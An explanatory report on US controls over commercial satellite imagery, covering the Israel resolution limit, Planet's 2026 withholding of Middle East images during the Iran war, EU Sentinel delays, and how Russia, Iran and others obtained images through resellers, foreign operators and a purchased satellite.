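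Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, complained that the official review took over a year to reach the wrong answer, even though he and Zerbini had collected the evidence in two weeks. The two asked Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network with people in Washington, for help. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* presented the limit as another case of the United States treating Israel as an exception. Mimi Kirk, of the network's staff, raised the 2018 review at a meeting of NOAA's advisory committee in June 2019, and officials there acknowledged that they would conduct another in 2020.

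The new review, by NOAA analyst Sarah Brothers, found 12 companies in eight countries operating satellites that took images sharper than 2 metres. Another 13 countries had such satellites for both military and civilian use, and about half of them sold images. Of the 16 operators and resellers Brothers contacted, five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA tested 12 samples, the sharpest with 0.4-metre detail, and found that the sellers were advertising their products accurately. SpaceNews reported that the sellers provided the samples free, so NOAA didn't buy any images.

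On 21 July 2020 the Commerce Department changed the limit from 2 metres to 0.4 metres, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020). A 2-metre pixel covers 4 square metres of ground and a 0.4-metre pixel covers 0.16, so the same area gets 25 times as many pixels. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about two pixels at the old limit and about 50 at the new one.

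An Israeli Defence Ministry official warned that terrorist groups could use the sharper images to locate military and civilian infrastructure, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). Such groups could already try to buy equally sharp recent images from foreign companies, so the change probably made those images easier to get more than it gave the groups a new capability. The warning is stronger for old images, because the new limit also applies to archives, and American companies had sharp images from before 2012, when the Pléiades archive begins. The amendment's comparison covers only the detail of images, not how far back they go.

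Brothers attributed the reversal since 2018 to the growth of resellers, who had made foreign images easier to get. That can only be part of the explanation, because American resellers had already offered Zerbini and Fradley foreign images in 2017. The standard, that images must be "readily and consistently available", is also vague enough to support either result.

A limit tied to foreign supply is meant to loosen as foreign companies improve, but this one loosened only after someone measured the supply and officials changed the limit, eight years after the first Pléiades sales. During those years, foreign companies could sell pictures of Israel that American companies had to blur. NOAA faced no penalty for skipping its annual reviews and, according to Zerbini and Fradley, had never had enough money to regulate the market properly. They suggest that the satellite companies had little to gain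 from raising the issue and risked annoying the administration.

The American limit also depends on which images officials count as available. The 2020 review did not count images from countries that have their own limits on resolution, so a foreign government can help keep the American limit tight by restricting its own companies. The tiers in the 2020 licensing rule depend on similar judgements about availability.

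If a limit on AI services depended on what foreign models can do, it would need to be checked much more often than the limit on images of Israel, because a new release could make the last comparison out of date. Each check would also be harder. Resolution is a single number that NOAA could test on free samples, whereas comparing Kimi K3 with the leading American models took repeated simulated cyberattacks.

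## The withholding of Middle East satellite images in 2026

During its 2026 war with Iran, the US government kept satellite images from the public by asking companies to withhold them, rather than ordering them to or buying up the images. Planet Labs, the supplier that news organisations relied on most, withheld most of its new pictures of Iran and the Gulf for about four months. Journalists still documented much of the damage to American bases, though later and less precisely, and Iran had other sources of images.

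### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which responded by attacking Israel and US bases in the Gulf. News organisations soon used satellite pictures, many of them Planet's, to report things the Pentagon had not disclosed. *Blind Spots* (2026), the Columbia Journalism Review's account of the hold, gives several examples. On 2 March CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The next day the New York Times published a first list of damage to US sites across the Gulf. Other outlets then showed that the United States had probably carried out the strike that killed 175 people at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

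Planet tightened its limits in three steps and relaxed them in July:

| Date in 2026 | Area | What Planet did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and adjacent conflict zones | Delayed new images by four days (96 hours) |
| 9 March | All of Iran and nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones | Delayed new images by 14 days |
| 4 April | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region | Withheld images taken since about 9 March indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
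| Early July | The Middle East archive | Made withheld images available again, without an announcement |

Sources disagree about some of these dates. CJR dates the second notice to 11 March, but CBS News, in *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), and Breaking Defense, in *Nowhere to hide* (2026), both saw the notice and date it to 9 March. Klippenstein's *Leaked Document* dates the first delay to 28 February, which is probably too early, since Aaj News' *Planet Labs restricts Middle East satellite imagery* (2026) reported on 11 March that Planet had imposed it "last week". CJR says the indefinite hold began on 8 March local time, while most other outlets say 9 March, probably because of time zones.

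The April notice applied retroactively to almost four weeks of images. If Planet had kept to its 14-day schedule, it had already released images taken between 9 March and about 21 March, and the new hold withheld them again. Customers who had downloaded them still had their copies.

Shakil reported that Planet had told customers it expected the hold to last until the conflict ended. In the meantime, it would release individual images for "urgent, mission-critical requirements" or in the public interest. The passages Planet's spokesperson gave to CJR did not include criteria for either exception, so a newspaper had to request an image and wait for a decision.

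### How Planet and Vantor restricted their images

Planet's satellites continued to photograph the region while the company withheld the images. According to SatNews, the satellites sent the images to the ground as usual and Planet stored them, but its software hid them from customers. Anyone who looked up one of several hundred blocked areas saw a notice that Planet was withholding the data.

Planet kept taking pictures during the hold, which made the hold easy to reverse. When Planet reopened the archive in July, researchers could go back through four months of the war, and SatNews reported that they found collapsed drone factories and newly fortified underground sites around Isfahan and Bushehr. When an AI developer refuses a request, the model never produces the answer, so the developer has nothing to release later.

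Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other large American supplier, restricted access more by customer than by area. Its controls can limit who may order new images, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces are operating or that an adversary is targeting. The company has long withheld pictures of American bases. In March it told The Spokesman-Review, for *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, that it would not delay the pictures of Iran it gives journalists through its News Bureau. It told Breaking Defense that it was slowing distribution of the bureau's pictures of the Persian Gulf. CJR found that Vantor's wartime releases mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, and that its occasional releases from the Gulf stopped within days.

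Vantor's approach does less harm to trusted customers, who may be able to keep buying images. But it depends on Vantor knowing who its customers are and what they will do with the images. Planet didn't need to know this to impose its hold, though it had to make that kind of judgement whenever it considered an exception.

### Whether the government asked

In March, Planet presented the delays as its own decision. Its spokesperson told The Spokesman-Review that the 14-day delay was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government". Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* reported that Planet also denied acting on a government request. Yet three industry sources told Breaking Defense that US officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access to images of the region. Planet acknowledged consulting experts inside the government, and if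 officials explain their worries during a consultation, it may be hard to tell from a request.

In April, Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". *US request prompts Planet Labs to withhold Iran war images* (Sharma and Clark, 2026) also described a request to withhold images voluntarily. SatNews called the measure a directive, but it also wrote in August that "the White House asked, and the imagery went away".

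Vantor's account does not fit Planet's. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, and CJR that it had received no explicit request. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask a company that already had controls in place, in which case Planet was wrong to write that they had asked everyone. Or Vantor may have received a request that was only implied. The government has not cleared this up. The Pentagon and the two agencies that buy most satellite images for American intelligence, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the National Reconnaissance Office, declined to comment.

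### Why a request was enough

The most obvious reason is money, since Planet and Vantor both hold contracts with American intelligence agencies. Some operators get as much as 59% of their revenue from US defence and intelligence work, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026). Defence and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50% in 2025, according to CJR. Planet also has a subsidiary for selling to the US government, and a former director of NGA chairs its board.

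A rough calculation, with partly invented numbers, shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a company earns 59% of its revenue from the US government and 41% from everyone else, and images of the Middle East bring in a twentieth of that 41%. Withholding them costs the company about 2% of its revenue. If refusing carried even a 4% chance of losing all its government work, the expected loss would be 0.04 × 59%, or about 2.4%, so the company would have a financial reason to comply even if the government made no threat.

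An industry source told Klippenstein much the same, saying that almost every company in the business depends on government contracts and that "after Anthropic, nobody is interested in putting up a fight". The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to let the military use its Claude models for certain purposes. One anonymous source is weak evidence of what the industry thinks, but satellite executives had good reason to follow that dispute.

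The possibility of a formal order may also have influenced Planet's decision to withhold images. Under the 2020 licensing rule, the government can issue a limited-operations directive only for satellites without a foreign equivalent, which are those in Tiers 2 and 3. Reports on the hold do not give the tier of Planet's satellites, and its two fleets may well be in different tiers. The SkySat satellites take images at 50-centimetre resolution, which compete with images of the same resolution from Airbus's Pléiades satellites, so SkySat is probably in Tier 1. The PlanetScope satellites photograph most of the world's land every day at 3-metre resolution, a frequency that CJR calls unparalleled among commercial operators. Because the rule takes account of how often a satellite revisits a place when assigning tiers, PlanetScope is more likely to be in Tier 2 or 3.

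If that is right, the government could have ordered Planet to withhold its daily 3-metre pictures but not its sharper ones, which are more useful for choosing a target within a base. The request covered both. Because it was only a request, officials also did not have to aim for the smallest area and the shortest time. An order covering all of Iran and the Gulf states until the end of a war would have been hard to reconcile with that standard.

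Planet may also have agreed with the government. Iranian strikes were killing Americans at bases that Planet's satellites photographed every day, and the company had already imposed two delays before the request it acknowledged in April. An executive who feared contributing to the next attack would have needed little persuading. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this mattered compared with the contracts, because both were reasons to comply.

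Withholding images voluntarily could expose Planet to breach-of-contract claims. Under its 2023 customer agreement, a halt ordered by its licensing authorities is not a breach, but a customer who had paid for images of the Gulf could argue that this protection doesn't cover a halt Planet agreed to.

### The Space Force's advice on wording

As the bombing began, the US Space Force also issued guidance to satellite operators on how to describe their images. Klippenstein obtained the guidance, which listed "language and terms to avoid" when describing Iranian damage to American bases. It asked companies to avoid wording that implied an assessment of battle damage, such as "Target destroyed" or "Structure rendered inoperable". One slide gave "Imagery shows the structure largely collapsed with debris covering the building footprint" as the approved alternative to "Strike successfully destroyed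 the facility."

The approved sentence is arguably better, since a photograph can show that a roof has fallen in but not whether the equipment underneath still works. Klippenstein nonetheless calls the guidance censorship, and his sources told him it went to nearly every commercial satellite company, including those that supply the news media. If a company followed the guidance, readers would have to infer that Iran had knocked out a radar.

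The guidance goes further than a directive could, because the licensing rule doesn't let the government dictate a company's captions. A law that dictated captions would face a much stronger First Amendment objection than shutter control does. That objection never arose, because the Space Force framed the guidance as advice.

### A slower, published decision in Europe

The United States also asked the European Union to delay releasing satellite images of the Gulf. American officials made the request to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, on 26 May, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The EU's Copernicus programme runs the Sentinel satellites, whose images are free to everyone, and journalists had turned to them once Planet's were no longer available. The Council of the EU (2026) agreed on 13 July to delay data from the Sentinel-1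 and Sentinel-2 satellites by 24 hours. The Council wanted to prevent uses of the images that could threaten the Union, its member states or their allies, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026).

The EU Council's decision covers only part of the Gulf of Oman, with coordinates in an annex, although news reports described the area as the Gulf. The Council took seven weeks to reach the decision. It published the area and how long images would be delayed in the EU's official journal, so anyone who objects can see what was decided. Planet told customers about its hold by email, and the request behind it has not appeared in any official journal. The EU's procedure would have been too slow for the first weeks of the war, when the images were most sensitive, but an informal request could have covered those weeks while officials prepared a formal decision.

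### Earlier limits in Gaza and Ukraine

Companies had withheld images of wars before without being ordered to. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar limited or delayed pictures of the area. Planet's delay for Gaza was at one point 30 days, according to Particle News' *Planet imposes 14-day hold on Middle East imagery as Vantor adds controls* (2026). In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory that Russia might use. CJR considers the area and duration of the 2026 limits unprecedented. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, therefore understated the change when he told CJR that the limits were "business as usual" and that the only difference was that the public knew.

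American policy had been different when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Breaking Defense, officials encouraged companies to publish pictures of Russian forces. They also bought unclassified images they could share with Kyiv. In 2025 President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine, and the government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to the images American officials had bought.

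The United States could suspend Ukraine's access without shutter control because it was the customer and Ukraine was using its subscription. This access-based control did not depend on how Ukraine used the images, and Ukraine had broken no rule about their use. Afterwards, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems.

### What journalists could still find out

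In early May the Washington Post reported damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. Its reporters started with pictures that Iran had published to advertise its strikes. Kelevitch (2026) explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the Post worked out the locations of 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2. The reporters also laid the Iranian images over the most recent sharp pictures they could get from Planet. In a separate search of older Planet images, they found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in Iran's.

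Sentinel-2's images were good enough to check the Iranian pictures but could not have replaced Planet's. Its smallest pixels are 10 metres across, so a 30-by-20-metre building fills six of them. The same building fills about 67 pixels in Planet's 3-metre images and 2,400 in its 50-centimetre ones. With six pixels, an analyst who already suspects a strike can see that something has changed, but it is much harder to find the damage without a tip or to tell a destroyed radar from a scorched roof.

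The count also depended on what Iran chose to show. Iran had no reason to publish its misses, and it may have lacked pictures of some of its hits, as the ten extra structures suggest. The Post's figure is best read as a minimum. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that with recent Planet images his team could have analysed the damage more precisely and been fully confident that the pictures were genuine.

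Other newsrooms found other ways around the hold. Bellingcat, the open-source investigations group, used radar data from Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Reuters used Copernicus images to identify a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. For *New Lines Magazine*, a journalist and his colleagues reconstructed Israeli strikes on Tehran's oil depots using data from weather satellites, models of smoke and wind, and social media videos. The magazine also bought sharper images from Airbus, which was still selling them, though later reports disputed how freely it was doing so.

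These methods work best when a reporter already knows where to look. Planet's daily coverage let Bellingcat find stories it was not looking for and follow ships that were smuggling grain and hiding their positions. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies similarly said that researchers could still get good pictures, but not often enough, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*.

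The alternatives are also slow. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the two sides are still arguing over what happened. The Post published its count two months after Planet's first delay. Other evidence was scarce while Planet's pictures were missing, because Iran had cut off most communications and Gulf governments were detaining people who filmed drone attacks. In the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*, the head of the mapping platform Soar.Atlas said he had seen "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery", which is harder to expose without a trusted picture to compare it with.

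### Whether the hold protected anyone

The security case for a delay is strong. Recent pictures show where aircraft are parked, where air defences stand, and whether an attacker's last strike worked or it needs to fire again. Planet had another reason to lengthen its original four-day delay. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher quoted by Hvylya, explained that the usual delays of 24 or 48 hours suited short exchanges in which Iran struck once. In 2026 Iran was firing repeated waves of missiles, so a picture several days old could still help it plan the next wave.

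Lair accepts this argument for a delay but not for an indefinite hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. He is right about anything that moves, since an aircraft will rarely be in the same place two weeks later. Hangars and fuel tanks will be, but Iran could already find those in archive pictures from before the war. A two-week-old picture adds information about damage and repairs, which might be useful in a campaign lasting months. That is a reason to withhold pictures of bases for longer than two weeks, but a poor one for withholding pictures of all of Iran. The damage there was mostly from American and Israeli strikes, and Iran did not need Planet's pictures to know what they had hit.

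Lair suspected that the hold had more to do with embarrassment over what satellite pictures had revealed, including the deaths of children at Minab and of Americans in Kuwait. Bill Greer, a former Maxar manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite project Common Space, also thought the administration wanted to restrict the public's view of the war. Planet's first delay came within days of those reports, which fits their suspicion, but Iran was also attacking American bases in the same week, which fits the official explanation equally well.

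The size of the restricted area is better evidence for the critics. Abdel-Ghani, summarising a New York Times report from November, wrote that the restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no US forces are officially stationed. Рудич also mentions gaps in the images of South Sudan and Crete. A government that only wanted to protect its troops could have asked for restrictions only on a list of bases and a margin around each, which would have hindered journalists and aid organisations far less. Officials may have feared that such a list would reveal which sites mattered, but Iran already knew where the main American bases were. Protecting troops therefore cannot fully explain the hold, though none of this proves a wish to hide embarrassing pictures.

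The hold's effect on Iran is uncertain. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and several outlets reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China. Some specialists told Reuters that American pictures might be reaching Iran through other countries, a route the hold would have closed for new images. At best, the hold closed one of several sources. It probably hurt journalists more than it hurt Iran, because a state with its own satellite and powerful friends could replace Planet's pictures far more easily than a newspaper could.

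General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, seemed to doubt that the military could rely on such limits. Three days before Planet's April notice, he told a conference that the difficulty of hiding wartime operations was "just the way it is". He wanted war games to include an enemy that uses commercial images to choose its targets.

### The limits still in place in December 2026

SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had lifted its restrictions. Two days later, the United States resumed its attacks on Iran, according to Al Arabiya. In November, Abdel-Ghani reported that Planet had told clients it was again restricting images at the government's request. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the images to assess harm to civilians.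 On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the companies were still restricting access.

Planet may have restored access to only its older images in July, or it may have restored access to everything and withdrawn it again when the fighting resumed. Either would fit its April statement that the hold would last until the conflict ended. Abdel-Ghani's article included a newer Planet image, taken on 18 September, of an airport in Saudi Arabia, but this could have been one of the case-by-case exceptions.

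Gulf governments have been looking for satellite images that Washington cannot withhold. Kelevitch describes a defence pact that Saudi Arabia signed in August with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which operate imaging satellites. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimetres. It launched all five before the war, so the hold did not prompt that investment, though it has made such investments look wiser. But the satellites come from a partnership with a Finnish company, which is subject to EU export controls. Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states have exchanged dependence on the United States for dependence on other countries.

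The US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the commercial imaging industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. If the plan works through contracts, it could cover the Tier 1 satellites that the 2020 rule exempts from orders, and turn the pressure of 2026 into a written obligation. The plan would not bind foreign companies that do no business with the US government. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same areas.

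## How restricted buyers obtained satellite images through resellers

Planet's 2026 hold applied to almost every customer, but American satellite companies usually sell to anyone the law allows, often through other firms. A buyer they must refuse can still get images through a reseller that hides the buyer's identity, from a foreign operator that needs no US licence, or by buying a satellite. An American company's customer checks work only against the first of these routes. Leaked documents describe Iran's purchase of a satellite, but most of the evidence that resellers have hidden buyers comes from the timing of orders.

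### From the satellite to the end user

A picture may pass from the satellite operator to a distributor, and then into a customer's own product, before anyone uses it. Customers can also order new pictures through online marketplaces. UP42, a Berlin company, began letting its customers order them from Maxar's satellites in 2025, as SatNews reported. Maxar, which has since become Vantor, relied on the difference between a customer and a user when Ukraine lost access to Maxar's pictures in March 2025. Maxar (2025) said that Ukraine "is not a direct Maxar customer" and attributed any disruption to a decision by another customer, which was the US government.

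Licence agreements are meant to apply the operator's rules to everyone in this chain. Clauses like Planet's, which require resellers to pass on its restrictions or name the end user, let the operator check the named user and hold the reseller responsible. But if the reseller lies or the named company is a front, the operator's check won't cover the real buyer.

Buying an existing picture can be very quick. Graeme Wood described a test purchase in The Atlantic in March 2024 (reproduced at length in Balloon Juice, 2024). A colleague asked a reseller that works with Planet for a recent picture of Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about an hour's drive from the front. The colleague gave a name and a credit card number and had a high-resolution picture within minutes. The test doesn't prove that a Russian officer would have succeeded, since the reseller may have checked the name against a sanctions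 list, though an officer could have used someone else's name.

A reseller can hide the buyer's identity but not the place, the date or the number of earlier orders for the same spot. A single order for an image of a port reveals little about the buyer's purpose, because a commodity trader might want to count grain ships. Several orders for a remote airfield, followed by another just after a missile has hit it, look much more like someone choosing a target and checking the damage.

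Outsiders can see some of this pattern too. Many operators list their archived images by date and coordinates, and a Maxar subscriber told the Indian news site ThePrint that paying partners can see what other partners have ordered, unless the images are strategically important. They can't see who placed the order. Journalists could therefore compare orders with attacks, but not name the buyers.

### Pictures of Ukraine before Russian strikes

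Wood's clearest example is an airfield outside the Ukrainian town of Myrhorod. American companies received at least nine requests for pictures of it in the week before Russian missiles hit it on 2 April 2022. Someone asked for new pictures within a week of the strike. On 18 May someone ordered a Maxar picture of a large area of Lubny, another Ukrainian town. A missile struck two days later, and another order soon followed for the part of that area where it had landed. An executive at a firm that analyses satellite pictures compared orders with attacks and identified more than 350 strikes in the first year of the war.

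Molfar (2024), a Ukrainian investigations agency, examined 321 strikes from 2022. It found that in 277 of them (86%), someone had ordered satellite images of the exact location a few days before the strike.

That percentage is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Molfar does not compare the places Russia hit with places it did not hit, or with the same places in other weeks. Suppose satellites photographed a typical Ukrainian factory or airfield twice a week on average, at random times and for reasons unrelated to any strike. The chance of at least one picture in a given week would be 1 − e⁻², which is also 86%. Two pictures a week is not high for a country at war, given that Molfar searched the catalogues of at least a dozen companies and space agencies. A former US official told Wood that as many as five American agencies at once might be seeking pictures of Ukraine. Newspapers,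 aid groups and the Ukrainian government wanted them too. Operators also take pictures nobody has ordered, as Planet does every day.

Some of Molfar's examples don't involve American companies. For the period before the strikes on Lviv in late March 2022, Molfar found eight pictures covering the targets. They came from two Chinese suppliers, which Russia might have been able to approach openly.

A better test would compare orders in the week before each strike with orders for the same site in quieter weeks. Myrhorod might well stand out, and so might Pryvokzalne, a village of about 600 people, since Molfar found that a Maxar client had bought a picture of it two days before a Russian strike. But anyone who searches hundreds of strikes will find a few that closely followed an order by chance. Jack O'Connor, who teaches geospatial intelligence at Johns Hopkins University, told Wood that the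 data suggested the Russians were doing what Ukraine suspected but could not prove a causal link.

Molfar's undercover work is more persuasive. Its staff posed as Kazakh buyers and wrote to three Russian companies. They asked Geo-Alliance for recent pictures of Congo, to avoid suspicion. Geo-Alliance said it could buy through foreign companies, but the next day it offered pictures from a Chinese satellite instead. Geoproject, which Molfar describes as a Maxar reseller, agreed to sell. Innoter offered archive pictures from WorldView-2, a Maxar satellite, including some dated 16 November 2022.

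Maxar had told Wood that it "ceased all business with Russian entities, including resellers, in early March 2022". If Innoter could supply the November pictures, it must have got them through someone else. Molfar does not describe receiving a picture from any of the three firms, so its test showed that Russian firms were offering Maxar's products but not that they could deliver them. The test also does not support Molfar's conclusion that American suppliers would not check such a buyer, because it never reached an American supplier.

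Maxar declined to discuss specific orders and did not answer when Wood asked whether its resellers' customers had also stopped dealing with Russia. Planet reviewed more than a dozen cases and "did not find evidence of misuse or abuse", but would not explain how it reached that conclusion. Eight satellite companies did not respond to questions about Molfar's findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles* (2024).

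The companies had little reason to help Russia on purpose, since doing so would have risked their US government contracts. The former official recalled that early in the war, the companies regularly asked the government whether particular customers might be working for the Russians.

### The Pakistani partner and the orders over Pahalgam

A named reseller came under suspicion after attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. On 9 May, ThePrint's *Orders for Pahalgam satellite images from US firm peaked* reported that Maxar's portal had shown orders for high-resolution images of the area since June 2024. At least 12 orders came between 2 and 22 February 2025, double the usual number. There were none in March and one on 12 April, ten days before the attack.

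ThePrint linked the orders to Business Systems International (BSI), a Karachi company that had become a Maxar partner some months before the orders began. Partners can resell Maxar's products. BSI's founder, Obaidullah Syed, had pleaded guilty in 2022 to exporting American computer equipment without a licence. According to US authorities, he had lied about the end users, saying the equipment was for universities and his own businesses when it was going to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Satellite operators rely on resellers to tell the truth about end users.

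ThePrint acknowledged that no evidence ties BSI to the orders. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because a second ThePrint article, *Controversial Pakistani firm BSI removed as partner from US satellite company's website*, dates the partnership to 2023, at least five months before the first order. Indian government agencies and at least 11 Indian companies also deal with Maxar, and any of them might have wanted images of a region with so many soldiers. There is also no evidence that the attackers used a satellite image.

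Maxar replied that BSI had not ordered new pictures of Pahalgam or its surroundings in 2025, and had not bought any pictures of the area from Maxar's archive. If that is true, BSI did not place the February orders. The statement does not cover any new pictures BSI might have ordered in 2024, and Maxar did not say who the buyers were.

Hours after replying, Maxar removed BSI from its list of partners. It did not say whether it had ended the contract or whether it had checked Syed's background before signing it. The US Justice Department had published the case against him, so a search for his name should have revealed it. The episode is much stronger evidence that Maxar vetted BSI carelessly than that any image was diverted.

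### Where MizarVision got its pictures

MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, China, owns no satellites and uses AI to label aircraft and ships in other companies' pictures. In late February 2026, just before the Iran war, it began posting labelled pictures of American forces in the Middle East. It labelled seven E-3 radar planes and more than a dozen KC-135 tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. According to Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter about China, MizarVision told the South China Morning Post that it had both Western and Chinese suppliers, but would not say who had supplied which picture.

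Hu Bo, a maritime strategy specialist at Peking University, told Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that the pictures did not come from Chinese satellites, although many people had assumed they did. He had compared the time and viewing angle of the pictures with the published orbits of Chinese satellites, and he thought the pictures were too detailed for those satellites to have taken.

On 13 April John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the Pentagon that there was a "high likelihood" that Airbus had provided pictures to MizarVision. The committee's expert had modelled when four Airbus satellites could have photographed the base over 48 hours, checking whether each was in position, whether it could point its camera at the base, and whether there was enough daylight. At least one satellite met all three conditions during two windows of about ten hours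 each. Those windows cover most of the daylight in two days, so almost any daytime photograph of the base would have fallen within them. The modelling therefore shows only that Airbus could have taken the picture.

The letter's reasons for ruling out other suppliers are weak. It relies on Planet's statement that the pictures were not Planet's, and it does not mention Vantor, whose pictures are at least as sharp as Airbus's. It also argues that Chinese satellites cannot record details smaller than a metre, but two days later the Financial Times reported that Iran was using a Chinese-built satellite with half-metre resolution. Hu's comparison of orbits is the better reason to doubt a Chinese source, because it doesn't depend on resolution.

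Moolenaar also described a chain of business links between Airbus and MizarVision. Airbus has a joint venture with a Chinese research institute, which sold data services in 2021 to the satellite operator Chang Guang. Chang Guang reportedly supplies MizarVision. None of these links shows that anyone passed on an Airbus picture. If MizarVision's picture came from a Chang Guang satellite, Airbus was not involved.

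Airbus denied the allegations and said it complied with all applicable sanctions and export controls, according to Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran's use of commercial satellite photos*. Airbus could have complied even if one of its pictures reached MizarVision. Satellite pictures often pass through several intermediaries, as Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack* pointed out, and the United States did not sanction MizarVision until May. A distributor could have sold MizarVision an Airbus picture in February without Airbus knowing and without breaching those sanctions.

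The letter then linked MizarVision's posts to an Iranian attack on Prince Sultan on 27 March, which wounded at least 12 Americans and hit the types of aircraft that the posts had identified. MizarVision had kept posting pictures of the base, so Iran could have used them, but Iran already had its own satellite that could photograph the base.

### The satellite Iran bought in orbit

The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026) carried a Financial Times investigation that drew on leaked Iranian military documents. In September 2024 the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed to pay about 250 million renminbi ($36.6 million) for control of TEE-01B, a satellite that the Chinese company Earth Eye had built and launched. Earth Eye offers "in-orbit delivery", in which the customer takes over a satellite already in space. Another Chinese company, Emposat,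 agreed to provide the software and ground stations to run TEE-01B.

The satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. The logs also cover bases in Jordan, Kuwait and Djibouti, as well as civilian sites such as a desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates. Iran's best military satellite until then had a resolution of about 5 metres, too coarse to identify aircraft. A half-metre camera records 100 pixels in the area covered by one 5-metre pixel.

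Wood had found a website quoting $1,200 for a new picture of Odesa, and at that price $36.6 million would buy about 30,000 pictures. But owning a satellite also meant that Iran didn't need a satellite company to agree to each request, and that no reseller could impose a delay during a war. Foreign ground stations gave Iran another advantage, according to Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst. Its enemies had bombed Iran's own stations in 2025 and 2026, but they could hardly bomb a Chinese station in another country.

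These documents are far stronger evidence than a series of suspicious orders, because they identify a buyer, a price and a list of targets. Beijing dismissed the account as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. Earth Eye and Emposat did not respond to the Financial Times.

### The May 2026 sanctions

On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision, Earth Eye and Chang Guang. The U.S. State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) accused Earth Eye of providing pictures to Iran, Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests, and MizarVision of publishing "open-source images" of American military activity.

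The accusation against MizarVision does not fit its legal basis well. The department acted under a provision about services or assistance provided "to Iran", but the only conduct it described was publishing satellite pictures, which newspapers also do. It did not say who had supplied the pictures, so the sanctions did not settle the dispute over Airbus.

Such sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it. They probably matter least to Earth Eye, whose contract with Iran was in renminbi. The United States sanctioned Chang Guang in 2023, accusing it of supplying pictures to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. According to the State Department, the company later took pictures for Iran anyway. Chang Guang has denied earlier accusations that it helped Russian fighters in Ukraine and the Houthis in Yemen.

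MizarVision has more to lose because it depends on other companies' images. American operators can no longer sell to it, and European operators with Pentagon contracts would be unwise to. But it can still buy from Chinese operators, and *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*, in the trade publication China in Space, described the sanctions as unlikely to have much effect. In August the United States turned to the buyers. The U.S. State Department's *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) named Dadenegar, an Iranian company that the department said had used commercial Chinese images to help the military choose targets and assess damage.

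### A different remedy for each route

| How the buyer gets pictures | Example | Who could stop it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reseller hides the buyer | Innoter's offer of Maxar pictures taken after Maxar had left Russia | The satellite operator | Check end users, make test purchases, drop dishonest resellers |
| A foreign operator sells the pictures | Chang Guang's alleged work for Iran | The operator's own government | Diplomacy, licence conditions, sanctions |
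| The buyer owns a satellite | Iran's TEE-01B | The seller's government before the transfer, the ground-station company afterwards | Export controls, pressure on the ground-station company |

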